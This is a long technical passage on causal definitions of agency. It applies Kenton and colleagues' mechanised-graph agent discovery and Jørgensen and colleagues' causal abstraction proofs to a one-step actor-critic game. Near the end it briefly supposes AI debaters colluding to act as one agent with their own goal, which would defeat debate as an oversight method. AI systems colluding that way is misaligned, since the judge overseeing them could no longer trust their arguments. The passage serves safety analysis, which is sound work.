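Changing something around an actor and a critic can show how the two are connected. If the critic corrects its table and the actor then switches to another action, the change has reached the actor through the critic. Kenton and colleagues propose defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently, a definition that experiments of this kind can test. They also give a procedure for working out, under certain assumptions, which variables are decisions, what each decision is for, and how many agents there are.

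The definition covers only part of what people mean by agency. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues interpret agency as goal-directedness, or acting as if trying to steer the world in a particular direction. Adaptation is evidence of such steering, and an experimenter can check for adaptation without knowing the direction in advance.

### Rules as variables

An ordinary causal graph has variables for what happens in a round, such as the action, the state and the reward, but not for the rules that connect them, such as the probability that action 1 leads to state 1. Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, whose value is the rule by which the ordinary variable depends on its causes. For a chance variable this rule is a set of probabilities, and for a decision it is the policy. The result is a *mechanised causal graph*, which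 can also contain arrows from one mechanism to another. Ordinary variables cannot form a loop in this graph, but mechanisms can, because two agents can each adapt to the other's policy.

The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of slipping to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

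The three mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the placement of the cheese. If the cheese were on the left nine times out of ten, a mouse that had learned this would go left. If the placement of the cheese were unchanged but the mouse slipped three times out of four, going left would again be better, because the mouse would usually slide to the right. The policy therefore responds to both other mechanisms.

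This only works if the mouse has a chance to learn about the change. If someone moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled into going right, the mouse will still go right. That is an intervention on an ordinary variable. A *mechanism intervention* changes the rule before the policies settle. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference by imagining that someone puts the mouse in the squares again and again, and that it learns only from earlier rounds. A mechanism intervention lasts through all the rounds, and the experimenter records the mouse's policy once it has stopped changing. An ordinary intervention affects a single round after that point.

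Ordinary learning can produce an arrow from one rule to another. Kenton and colleagues show this for a program that repeatedly chooses a slot machine and receives a payout. The payout rule affects the payout in round 1, and the program uses that payout to revise its policy for round 2. If we leave the round 1 choice and payout out of the graph, an arrow from the payout rule to the policy remains. We can then merge the rules from the two rounds, so that each rule appears once.

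The formalism comes from Hammond and colleagues' *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). Its causal games combine the influence diagrams that game theorists use for several agents with Judea Pearl's causal models, which are used to study interventions and what would have happened otherwise. *Mechanised games* add the dependencies between the agents' policies and the probabilities that govern the game. The modeller of a mechanised game labels the decisions and utilities at the start, whereas Kenton and colleagues remove the labels and try to recover them from experiments.

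### Which rules respond to which

The first algorithm takes two variables at a time, fixes all the others, then changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. If it responds for at least one setting of the fixed variables, the algorithm draws an edge, an arrow from the changed variable to the one that responded. It repeats this for every pair, in both directions, and treats mechanisms like ordinary variables. Fixing everything else separates direct influence from influence that passes through a third variable.

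It then has to distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it values only as a means. The mouse adapts to the slipperiness of the ice, but its position matters to it only because of the cheese. Suppose someone hands out the cheese by tossing a coin, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse now has no reason to adapt to the ice. The algorithm runs this kind of test on each edge between mechanisms. An edge from the rule for some variable X to the rule for another variable D is *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

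- The rule for D still responds to the rule for X after the experimenter has made everything that X directly affects independent of its causes. This shows that X matters apart from its consequences.
- The rule for D stops responding once the experimenter has done the same to everything that D directly affects. This shows that the rule for D adapts because of what D brings about.

The experimenter must also make these cuts through mechanism interventions, so that any agent present can take them into account. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a terminal edge more loosely for a general audience, as one that would remain even if X had no outgoing arrows.

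For the mouse, the edge from the ice to the policy is not terminal, because it disappears when finding the cheese no longer depends on position. The edge from the cheese rule to the policy is terminal. Finding the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so it has no effects to cut. The mouse also stops responding to the cheese rule if its choice no longer affects its position.

The second algorithm needs no further experiments. It labels a variable as a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and as a utility if one leaves its mechanism. All others are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, so the algorithm finds one agent, which decides between left and right and has the cheese as its utility. If no rule in a system responds to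 any other, there are no terminal edges and the algorithm finds no agents.

### Testing the actor and the critic

The one-step game has six ordinary variables and therefore six mechanisms. In the original version, the critic's table contains 0.27 for action 0 and 0.76 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1.

Suppose we reverse the state probabilities, so that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.8 and action 1 with probability 0.1. Once both components have adapted, the table contains 0.76 for action 0 and 0.27 for action 1, and the actor takes action 0. The probability of a reward is again 0.76. From the outside, the pair has adapted exactly as a single agent with reward as its utility would.

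To find out how the change reached the actor, we have to let the components adapt separately.

| What can adapt after the reversal | Entry for action 0 | Entry for action 1 | Action taken | Probability of a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Only the actor | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Only the critic | 0.76 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Both components | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.76 |

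When the critic's table stays fixed, the actor keeps taking action 1 even though it is free to change. Its own utility is still 0.76, because that utility depends only on the table. With any other fixed table, the actor would also keep taking the action with the highest entry, however the states come about, so there is no edge from the state mechanism to the actor's policy.

Even when the actor has to keep taking action 1, the critic lowers its entry for that action from 0.76 to 0.27, so there is an edge from the state mechanism to the critic's policy. This edge is not terminal, because if the probability of a reward were 0.5 in both states, the critic's best entry would be 0.5 before and after the reversal, and the critic would not respond.

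The terminal edges appear when we change the utilities. If the actor's utility becomes the table entry for the action it did *not* take, and the table keeps its original values, the actor switches to action 0, which now gives it a utility of 0.76. It would do the same if the critic's error no longer depended on the prediction, so the edge from the rule for the actor's utility to the actor's policy is terminal. If the critic's utility becomes the negative squared distance between its prediction and one minus the reward, its best entry for action 1 falls from 0.76 to 0.24. The critic's utility affects nothing else in the game, so the corresponding edge for the critic is terminal too.

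Here are the results for all six mechanisms:

| Rule that changes | Actor's policy | Critic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| How the action affects the state | No edge | Edge |
| How the state affects the reward | No edge | Edge |
| How the actor's utility depends on the table and action | Terminal edge | Edge |
| How the critic's utility depends on the prediction and reward | No edge | Terminal edge |
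| The critic's policy | Edge | – |
| The actor's policy | – | Edge |

The edge from the actor's policy to the critic's exists because the actor's choices determine which table entries affect the critic's error. Under Jørgensen and colleagues' formulas, both entries are always exact, so the edge would disappear. The verdict would not change, because the edge is not terminal.

The second algorithm therefore finds two agents with the same decisions and utilities as in the original game, so neither agent's utility is the reward. The procedure would have ruled out the critic-only diagram behind Christiano's objection.

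But this verdict leaves out information in the mechanised graph. An edge runs from the state mechanism to the critic's policy, and another from there to the actor's policy, so the actor does adapt to changes in how its actions affect the state, as long as the critic can learn. Kenton and colleagues discuss a path of the same shape in their analysis of recommendation systems, where they say it can be interpreted as a sign that the system influences the user in a goal-directed way. On the same reading, the actor's influence on the state would be goal-directed. The second algorithm uses only terminal edges, so the path does not appear in its output. Two people could therefore run the same experiments and disagree about whether the system pursues reward, depending on which of the two graphs they used.

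Kenton and colleagues do not analyse the plain baseline design, but applying their definitions to it gives a different result. If we fix the prediction at 0.5 and reverse the state probabilities, the actor still learns to take action 0, because the reward enters its update directly. The state mechanism therefore has a direct edge to the actor's policy. The edge from the reward mechanism is terminal, because the actor would keep responding to the reward mechanism even if the critic's error no longer depended on the reward. The procedure would still find two agents, but the actor's utility would be the reward itself.

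### What the guarantee requires

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct graph of a game, including its decisions, utilities and agents. This result, their Theorem 1, depends on five assumptions:

1. **Separate agents.** Every agent has a decision that can affect one of its utilities along a path of forward arrows. An agent's decisions and utilities are all connected in this way, and different agents do not share a utility.
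2. **Best responses.** After any mechanism intervention, every agent adopts a policy with the highest expected utility, given the policies of the others, in every situation it could face.
3. **Consistent choices between ties.** If several policies are equally good, an agent always chooses between them in the same order of preference.
4. **No other purposeful rules.** Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal edges running into them.
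5. **Free intervention.** The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way at all.

The proof shows why the experimenter needs so much freedom. When a decision can affect a utility through several steps, the experimenter makes each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the utility is 1 if the agent chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0. The agent chooses 1. The experimenter then inverts the rule for the utility, and the agent switches to 0. This response reveals the edge, however weak the connection was in the original game. The rule about ties prevents false edges, which could otherwise appear if an agent changed its policy for no reason.

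The one-step game satisfies the assumption about separate agents because the actor and critic have no utility in common. The action affects the actor's utility, and the table affects the critic's. In some versions of PPO, however, the actor and critic share a neural network, so one set of parameters produces both the policy and the prediction. Fixing those parameters to keep the critic from changing also fixes much of the actor, which violates the assumption of free intervention.

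The hardest assumption for a real learner to meet is that its policy is a best response. An actor changes its probabilities in small steps and may stop at a local peak. In SAC, the actor's policy is a best response only if we include the bonus for randomness in its utility. A frozen policy cannot respond to an intervention at all, and if the policy is still being trained, the experimenter has to wait after every intervention until learning has finished. If the wait is too short, a slow response looks like a missing edge.

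Even exact best responses do not guarantee the switch to action 0 in the example. Suppose the actor takes action 1 after the reversal, and the critic's table contains 0.2 for action 0 and 0.27 for action 1. The actor keeps taking action 1 because its entry is higher, and the critic does not correct the 0.2 because the actor never takes action 0. Each component's behaviour is a best response to the other's, but they get a reward with probability 0.27 when 0.76 is available. The game then has more than one stable outcome, while Kenton and colleagues assume that there is exactly one after every intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues' formulas remove the bad outcome by making both entries accurate. In a real system, the actor has to try action 0 often enough for the critic to learn its value.

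The assumption about ties is a smaller problem. Neural networks usually start from random parameters, so two training runs under the same rules may end with different policies when two actions are equally good. An experimenter who compares one run before a change with one run after it could mistake such a difference for a response to the change. Comparing many runs would help, though it requires more training.

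Whether a system contains other purposeful rules depends on its surroundings. In a fixed simulator, the rules for the state and the reward do not adapt to anything. But in language model training, engineers may retrain the reward model on the actor's recent answers so that it keeps matching human judgements. The rule that produces the reward then changes to stay accurate, so this method would identify a further agent. By that standard, a modeller who had drawn the reward as a chance variable would be wrong.

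A small tabular actor-critic program, run in a simulator with plenty of exploration, comes fairly close to meeting all five assumptions, because the experimenter can rewrite the reward, reverse the state probabilities and overwrite the critic's table. A robot that learns in the real world doesn't allow this, because nobody can make its motors respond to commands in every conceivable way. Kenton and colleagues list weaker conditions under which the second algorithm still finds a decision. The graph has to include the utility or a variable on the way to it, and that variable has to matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter also needs interventions that change the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. However, the algorithm may then also report decisions that do not exist.

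### Shared and indirect utilities

Kenton and colleagues describe two games that violate the assumption about separate agents. One is an *assistance game*, in which a robot helps a human without knowing the human's preferences. The human makes two decisions based on those preferences, and the robot makes two decisions after watching what the human does. For example, the human might reach for a teapot, and the robot might then boil some water. All four decisions affect a single utility that the human and the robot share.

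The first algorithm draws what Kenton and colleagues believe to be the correct mechanised graph. The second then wrongly assigns all four decisions to one agent, because terminal edges connect the shared utility to all of them. The graph with one agent doesn't show that the human and the robot know different things and might misunderstand each other.

Kenton and colleagues hope that a later version could use loops between policies to tell such agents apart. For example, how a human should signal a preference depends on how the robot interprets signals, and vice versa. The policies of a single agent that remembers enough of what it knew and did would not form such a loop. They only suggest this approach and do not test it.

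The mistake shows that the method divides a system by the utilities of its parts. The investment fund with separate bonuses for its analysts and traders would count as two agents, if we treat each department as making one decision. If the fund paid everyone a share of the profit instead, it would count as one agent, even if the same people made the same trades. The finding that an actor-critic system contains two agents therefore mostly reflects its two different training signals, and does not tell us how closely the two components work together.

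In the other game, one agent has no direct way to affect its own utility. For example, a manager might set a bonus while a worker decides how hard to work without seeing the bonus. The bonus affects only the worker's utility, and the worker's effort affects both. Within one round, the manager gains nothing by changing the bonus. But over many rounds the worker's policy adapts to the manager's, so a manager who understood this could benefit from paying more. The procedure does not identify the manager as an agent, and it labels both the manager's decision and utility as chance variables.

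The critic has an indirect route of this kind in addition to its direct one, because its policy affects the actor's policy, which in turn affects the reward and the critic's own error. The best-response assumption stops the critic from exploiting this route by requiring each agent to treat the other's policy as fixed. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use such influence. The bias that Garcin and colleagues found in separately trained critics suggests that the assumption may not hold exactly in practice.

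### Can experiments find agents?

Kenton and colleagues present their method as a way to discover agents from empirical data. Roman Leventov argued in an online response that it is not valid for this purpose. His main objection is that if nobody can change a mechanism directly, and we know it only through the behaviour of the variable it is supposed to control, then it is a product of the modeller's imagination and could be anything. He thought that only a belief about the mechanism really exists, in the modeller's head or the mouse's. A belief results from observations, so in his view the arrow should run from the ordinary variable to the mechanism.

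Leventov also thought that the line between mechanisms and ordinary variables was unclear. A recommendation system's model of its user describes how the user behaves, which sounds like a mechanism, but it is an ordinary variable in the diagram that Kenton and colleagues discuss. He added that the method assumes policies stay fixed within a round. But people can change their policy after a single event, and others who know this will take it into account.

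Another reader made the related point that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into policies and everything else, but that a physical system does not come with that division. For example, it is hard to say whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, or what an ant would have to represent for its decision to fight to count as one. This reader thought the paper did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it. The forum post *Unsupervised agent discovery* takes up this problem and calls for a method that can find agents in raw, unlabelled data, because our intuitions may miss an agent that is spread across many parts.

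One of the paper's authors agreed that the formalism relies on dividing the variables, and said the paper should have given more prominence to the derivation that produces the mechanisms from the ordinary variables of a repeated game. On the spinal reflex, he answered that evolution in another environment would have given people other reflexes. The adaptation therefore lies in evolution, just as a thermostat's lies in its designers' choices.

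The claims about experiments in the discussion were also more modest than the paper's abstract might suggest. One author wrote that the work's main value was conceptual and that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. He cared mainly that someone could run the experiment in principle, because this gives claims about agents a definite meaning.

The time required is another reason to doubt that people will often run the full procedure. Kenton estimated, without having considered it in detail, that it would grow with the square of the number of variables. That is a fair estimate of how the number of pairs to test grows. The one-step game has 12 variables including its mechanisms, which makes 132 ordered pairs. But the basic version may have to test each pair under every setting of the other ten variables, which means up to 1,024 combinations even with only two settings per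 variable. Each change to a mechanism would also require new training. The paper notes that more efficient methods exist, though they need further assumptions.

Leventov's main objection has less force for an actor-critic program than for a mouse. Its engineers can read and overwrite the critic's table, the actor's parameters and, in a simulator, the rules for states and rewards, so these mechanisms are not imaginary. They can also decide when training stops and a test round begins. But engineers who know all this can often work out the edges without experiments, as we did for the one-step game by calculating best responses from its known rules. Experiments become more useful when a large network replaces the table and nobody can tell from the code what the actor will respond to, but the theorem's assumptions are also least likely to hold then.

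## When one agent can stand for two

The experiments on the one-step game find two agents, but Kenton and colleagues' simpler diagram, A → S → R, has only one, whose utility is the reward. They called this diagram an accurate but less detailed description of the same system. They did not explain why a modeller may delete the critic and both original utilities, then give the remaining decision a utility that neither the actor nor the critic had.

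Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing argument using *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one.

### When a simple model can replace a detailed one

Engineers can predict the pressure of a litre of gas without following any of its roughly 10²² molecules. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) argued that for a simple model to stand in for a detailed one in this way, the two must agree about the effects of interventions.

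Total cholesterol is an example of a simplification that fails. Researchers once studied how total blood cholesterol affects heart disease, and their experiments contradicted each other. A higher total led to less disease in some and more in others. The total is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects. A diet that raises LDL by 20 units and a diet that raises HDL by 20 units both raise the total by 20, but the first increases the risk of heart disease and the second reduces it. A model that contains only the total can't predict how raising it will affect heart disease.

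Rubenstein and colleagues make the requirement precise with two translations. One turns every state of the detailed model into a state of the simple model, for example by adding LDL and HDL together. The other turns interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simple one. We can then predict the result of an intervention by carrying it out in the detailed model and translating the outcome, or by translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model. If both methods give the same probabilities for every intervention that the modeller allows, the simple model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one. Every intervention on the simple model must also have a counterpart in the detailed model. If one intervention extends another, as removing two light bulbs extends removing one, its translation must also extend the translation of the other.

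Whether a simple model passes this test depends on which interventions the modeller allows. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in a model without loops, dropping any variable that nobody intervenes on loses no causal information about the other variables. They also warn that their examples of exact transformations would fail if the modeller allowed more interventions.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that this definition accepts too much, partly because the modeller can freely choose how to translate interventions. In one of their examples, one room has a second lamp that always copies the first, and another room has two lamps with separate switches. The only intervention allowed in the first room is to set the first lamp, and the only one allowed in the second is to set both lamps the same way. Each room's model can then count as a transformation of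 the other, although the wiring is different.

They therefore derive the translation of interventions from the translation of states. In a *strong* abstraction, every possible intervention on the simple model must also have a counterpart in the detailed model, and the simple model must give correct answers for every detailed intervention that their rule can translate, including those the modeller would prefer to ignore. In a *constructive* abstraction, each variable in the simple model also summarises its own cluster of detailed variables. For example, a model of an election might replace 99 votes with three totals, one for each group of 33 voters.

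*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes constructive abstraction as perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction and particularly useful for AI models. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstraction as a looser notion, because the clusters of detailed variables need not correspond to the variables of the simple model.

### Defining an agent in both models

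Jørgensen and colleagues extend this theory to mechanised graphs, so that it covers models with agents. They define an agent using the *context* of a decision, which is a setting of all the rules except the decision's own policy. A *rationality relation* specifies which policies an agent might adopt in each context. Under the best-response relation, which they mostly use, these are the policies with the highest expected utility. A decision counts as an agent, relative to a given rationality relation and utility, if in every context it adopts a policy that the relation allows.

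In the one-step game, the actor is an agent relative to best response and the utility Q(A), because it takes the action with the highest entry whatever the table contains. It is not an agent relative to best response and the reward, because with the misleading table of 0.95 and 0.5 it takes action 0 although action 1 would earn more.

In this framework, a utility is a function of the ordinary variables and does not need a variable of its own. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine two agents, one that wants more bicycles in the world and one that wants fewer. If each utility had its own variable, the two variables would depend on each other logically, not causally, and causal models are not designed to handle logical dependence.

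The definition is very easy to satisfy. If the utility is the same for every outcome, every policy is a best response, so even the rock in the pipe is an agent relative to that utility. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this, but note that such a description is not useful for prediction. They define a *non-trivial agent* as one whose behaviour also differs between at least two contexts. The rock fails this condition because it does the same thing in every pipe. But the condition only concerns behaviour, so something whose behaviour does differ can still be a non-trivial agent relative to a constant utility.

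To connect a simple model to a detailed one, the modeller first decides which variables in the detailed model each variable in the simple model stands for. Each variable in the detailed model can belong to at most one in the simple model. *Value mappings* then translate the values of ordinary variables, and *intervention mappings* translate changes to rules, though not necessarily every possible change. The simple model is an *abstraction* of the detailed one if both give the same probabilities for the simple model's variables under every combination of changes that the mappings cover, including no change. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible setting of each rule in the simple model also has a counterpart in the detailed one.

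Apart from this, Jørgensen and colleagues leave the choice of intervention mappings to the modeller, because they think any further restrictions should depend on the application. Beckers and Halpern objected to this kind of freedom. In the actor-critic example, the mappings keep every value the same, so the freedom matters only for what the mappings leave out.

If a game has several stable combinations of policies, the two models must agree on all of them. Jørgensen and colleagues show how demanding this is with an example of two agents who share a utility. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. The utility is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 if their choices differ. Both outcomes in which the agents match are stable, because neither agent gains by switching alone. A single agent that made both choices would always choose 1 for both, so it is not an abstraction of the pair, even though the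 two agents share a utility. It would be an abstraction if each of the two agents assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, because both would then choose 1.

### The proof for the actor and the critic

Jørgensen and colleagues prove in Proposition 17 that the single-agent model is a strong abstraction of the one-step game, and that its agent is a best-response agent whose utility is the reward.

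The simple model keeps the action, the state and the reward, together with their rules, and every value translates into itself. The critic's table Q, the prediction Y and the critic's utility W have no counterpart. Let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in state 0 and state 1, and let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities that action 0 and action 1 lead to state 1. In the detailed model, the critic's entries are:

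- action 0: Q₀ = (1 − s₀)r₀ + s₀r₁
- action 1: Q₁ = (1 − s₁)r₀ + s₁r₁

The actor takes action 1 if Q₀ ≤ Q₁ and action 0 otherwise. The agent in the simple model has no table. It takes action 1 if

(1 − s₀)r₀ + s₀r₁ ≤ (1 − s₁)r₀ + s₁r₁

and action 0 otherwise. The proof then has four steps.

1. Every setting of a rule in the simple model has a counterpart in the detailed model, namely the same setting. If the simple model is an abstraction at all, it is therefore a strong one.
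2. Suppose someone changes the state probabilities, the reward probabilities or both. The critic's entries change according to the formulas. Substituting the formulas for Q₀ and Q₁ into the actor's rule gives exactly the rule of the single agent, so both models take the same action for all values of r₀, r₁, s₀ and s₁. Since the state and the reward then follow the same rules in both models, all the probabilities match.
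3. Suppose someone also fixes the policy. Both models take the fixed action, and the critic's table no longer makes any difference to the action, the state or the reward. The probabilities match again.
4. The two sides of the single agent's inequality are the expected rewards of action 0 and action 1. The agent therefore always takes an action with the highest expected reward, which is what best response requires when the utility is the reward.

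Subtracting Q₀ from Q₁ gives (s₁ − s₀)(r₁ − r₀), which is positive if action 1 is more likely to lead to the state with the better chance of a reward and negative if action 0 is. Under this rule, the pair therefore takes the action more likely to lead to that state.

As a check, suppose the reward probabilities change from 0.2 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.2, while the state probabilities stay at 0.1 and 0.8. The expected reward is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 for action 0 and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34 for action 1. These numbers appear in the critic's table in the detailed model, where the actor follows them, and the agent in the simple model compares them directly, so both the actor and the agent choose action 0. The table below shows this case and several others.

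| Change to the original game | Critic's entries for actions 0 and 1 | Actor's action | Single agent's action | Probability of a reward, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 and 0.76 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Reward probabilities swapped | 0.83 and 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| State probabilities swapped | 0.76 and 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Both swapped | 0.34 and 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Reward probability 0.5 in both states | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
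| Policy fixed at action 0 | 0.27 and 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

The proof is short because the critic's formulas make its entries always equal the expected rewards, so choosing the highest entry is the same as choosing the highest expected reward. Rubenstein and colleagues' theorem about dropping variables leads to much the same conclusion. In these formulas, the state and reward rules determine the critic's table, and the table determines the policy, with no loop. If nobody intervenes on the table, we can remove it and connect the state and reward rules directly to the policy.

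The result is still informative. Kenton and colleagues had said only that the simple diagram was accurate. The proof identifies the assumption that makes it accurate, which is that the critic is exact, and the interventions for which it holds.

### What the single-agent model allows us to conclude

The simple model has one agent, so Everitt and colleagues' graphical criterion applies. Under this criterion, the agent can have a control incentive on both the state and the reward. We calculated earlier that, with the original numbers, such an agent does have this incentive on the state, and the same calculation shows that it has one on the reward.

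The simple model also meets Kenton and colleagues' condition for trusting the criterion, because neither the state rule nor the reward rule responds to other rules. The critic-only diagram behind Christiano's objection fails that condition, which is a good reason to prefer the conclusion drawn from the single-agent diagram.

The single-agent model doesn't conflict with the experiments that found two agents. Kenton and colleagues stress that a variable is a decision or a utility only relative to the other variables in the model. Suppose an experimenter applies their procedure to only the action, the state and the reward, and leaves out the critic, which still adapts. The policy then responds to both the state rule and the reward rule. The edge from the state rule is not terminal, because the policy would stop responding to it if both states had the same probability of a reward. The edge from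 the reward rule is terminal, because the reward affects nothing else in this smaller graph. The policy stops responding to the reward rule once the action has no effect on the state. The procedure therefore finds one agent, with the reward as its utility, whereas it finds two agents when the critic is included.

This also weakens the sceptic's premise that a whole has only the goals its parts have. If having a goal means being a best-response agent relative to some utility, the one-step game is a counterexample, because the whole is such an agent relative to the reward and neither part is. The one-step game and the example of the two agents who chose between 0 and 1 together show that a shared utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to act as one agent.

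The faulty actor that reads the table's two entries in the wrong order is an even clearer counterexample. Substituting the critic's formulas into this actor's rule gives a rule that always takes the action with the lower expected reward. The combined system is then a best-response agent relative to the negative of the reward. A small change in how the components are connected has made the system minimise reward instead of maximising it, although the components' aims have not changed.

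The sceptic can still reject the behavioural definition of a goal, for instance by insisting that a goal has to be represented somewhere in the system. Jørgensen and colleagues' proposition shows only that the reward is one utility that fits the behaviour, and others may fit equally well. But the proposition does support the adaptation claim for the whole system. To predict how the pair will respond to new state or reward probabilities, one can calculate which action has the higher expected reward and ignore the critic.

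### Interventions on the critic

This method fails if someone interferes with the critic. Suppose an engineer fixes the critic's table at 0.9 for action 0 and 0.1 for action 1, and leaves the state and reward probabilities unchanged. The actor then takes action 0 and gets a reward with probability 0.27, whereas an agent that was maximising reward would take action 1 and get one with probability 0.76.

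This does not contradict Proposition 17, because no variable in the simple model stands for the critic, so the intervention mappings do not cover this change. If we translate the change as no intervention, the simple model wrongly predicts action 1 and a reward probability of 0.76. If we translate it as forcing the single agent to take action 0, the simple model gives the right probabilities. But forcing the action overrules the agent, so the model no longer explains the choice by the agent's pursuit of reward. To know which action to force, we would also need to know what the table contains and how the actor reads it, and the simple model was supposed to leave out those details.

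It is more natural to say that the system has been misled about which action yields reward. The simple model can't represent this because it has no variable for what the agent expects. Its agent always chooses according to the actual probabilities.

Beckers and Halpern give a physical example with the same structure. The detailed model contains an object's speed, height and mass, and the simple model only its kinetic and potential energy. If an object moves at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre, doubling its mass from 1 to 2 kilograms raises its kinetic energy from 0.5 to 1 joule and its potential energy from 9.81 to 19.62 joules. But under their translation rule, setting the mass counts as no intervention on the energies, because any pair of energies is still possible with a suitable speed and height. The simple model therefore predicts no change, and it is not a strong abstraction.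 They recommend disallowing interventions on the mass alone, which leaves an abstraction they consider sensible and useful.

We can apply the same rule to the critic if we treat the rules in the one-step game as ordinary variables. Fixing the table leaves every combination of policy, state probabilities and reward probabilities possible, so it counts as making no intervention on the simple model, even though it can change the action. By Beckers and Halpern's standard, the single-agent model is therefore an abstraction only if we exclude interventions on the critic, and it is not a strong abstraction.

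Jørgensen and colleagues present their definition of a strong abstraction as analogous to this earlier one, but theirs only adds the requirement that every setting in the simple model has a counterpart. The proposition is correct under their definition, but readers who know the earlier sense of "strong" could easily mistake it for a stronger result.

The interventions missing from the one-agent model don't matter to someone who can change the task but can't access the program. But an engineer who might load a critic from an earlier training run, or stop updating the current one, needs the model with two agents. So does anyone who worries that an attacker could tamper with the critic.

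### How far the proposition reaches

Jørgensen and colleagues prove the proposition for a game with one step, two actions, two states and a reward of 0 or 1. The limits on actions and states are only for convenience. With any finite number of each, an exact critic's entry for each action is still that action's expected reward, and the same substitution works as long as both models break ties the same way.

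Other restrictions are harder to remove. One is that the formulas give the critic an exact entry for every action, including those the actor never takes. The critic's own utility does not require this, and without it the actor and critic can settle on the worse action. The detailed model would then have a stable outcome that the simple model lacks, so the two would no longer match.

The proof also relies on the rules being determined in order. The state and reward rules determine the critic's table, which determines the actor's policy, so there is exactly one solution. In a longer task, the value of an action depends on what the actor will do afterwards. The critic's table then also depends on the actor's policy, so this argument no longer guarantees a single solution.

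Finally, the proposition concerns policies that have already settled. Jørgensen and colleagues count this as an advantage because the framework applies whatever algorithm the agents used to reach those policies. To describe learners that only approximately optimise, they also suggest replacing exact best response with a weaker relation, such as one that allows any policy close to the best. But they do not model the learning process, and they note that agents learning at the same time can cycle without ever settling.

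### When no agent can appear in the simple model

It would also be useful to know when a group of components can't form an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give a first result of this kind in their Proposition 16. It concerns a strong abstraction and one variable in the simple model, and it has two conditions:

- The rules behind the corresponding detailed variables are *independent*, which means that they stay the same whatever happens to the other rules.
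- The value mappings do not merge different values of the variables that directly affect the variable in question.

If both hold, the variable is not a non-trivial agent in the simple model.

To prove this, we take any two contexts in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, the detailed model has interventions that produce each of them. The rules behind the variable are independent, so they are the same under both interventions, and the detailed variables respond to their direct causes in the same way. The translation hasn't merged any values of these causes, so the simple variable also responds to them in the same way in both contexts. Since the contexts were arbitrary, the simple variable's behaviour never changes, so it can't be a non-trivial agent, whose behaviour has to change at least once.

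The second condition rules out cases where merging values makes a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose a fan always runs when the temperature is above 25 degrees, and a simple model records only whether a day is warm, meaning above 20 degrees. In a mild region, 10% of warm days might be above 25 degrees, so the fan runs on 10% of them. In a hotter region, it might run on 80%. Someone who had only the simple model would see the fan respond differently to warm days in the two regions, as if it had adapted to the climate.

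The proposition applies to an actor and a critic that have both stopped adapting. Their rules are then independent, and in the one-step game nothing directly affects the action, so there are no values to merge. No strong abstraction of the frozen pair can therefore turn the action into the decision of a non-trivial agent. This fits the earlier experiment with reversed state probabilities, where the frozen pair kept taking action 1 but a single agent with reward as its utility would have switched to action 0. The single-agent diagram is thus correct for the pair while both can adapt, but not once both are frozen.

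If only the critic is frozen, the action again stops responding to the state and reward probabilities. But the proposition does not cover this case, because the actor's rule would still respond if someone replaced the table, so it is not independent. The two conditions are sufficient to rule out an agent, but not necessary.

Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this could help check safety methods such as AI debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate could fail if the systems colluded and in effect became one agent with its own goal. As it stands, Proposition 16 would offer little reassurance while the debaters are still in training, because their policies adapt to each other. It could apply to debaters with frozen policies, but only if the model distinguished all the messages they might respond to, which would make it hard to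 keep the model simple.

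## What actor-critic learning reaches when the critic is imperfect

The single-agent description of the one-step game holds because the critic's entries are exact for both actions. A real critic learns only from the rewards the actor collects. It often has too few parameters to store every value, and the policy it evaluates keeps changing while it learns.

### Actions the actor never tries

In the reversed version of the one-step game, the actor and the critic could get stuck on the worse action. The same can happen in the original game if the actor always takes action 0 and the critic's table contains 0.27 for action 0 and 0.1 for action 1. The actor is following the higher entry, and the critic's expected squared error is

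0.27 × (1 − Q₀)² + 0.73 × Q₀²

This is smallest at Q₀ = 0.27, and Q₁ does not appear in it. The actor and the critic are therefore best responses to each other, and the pair earns a reward with probability 0.27 instead of 0.76. Any Q₁ below 0.27 gives the same result.

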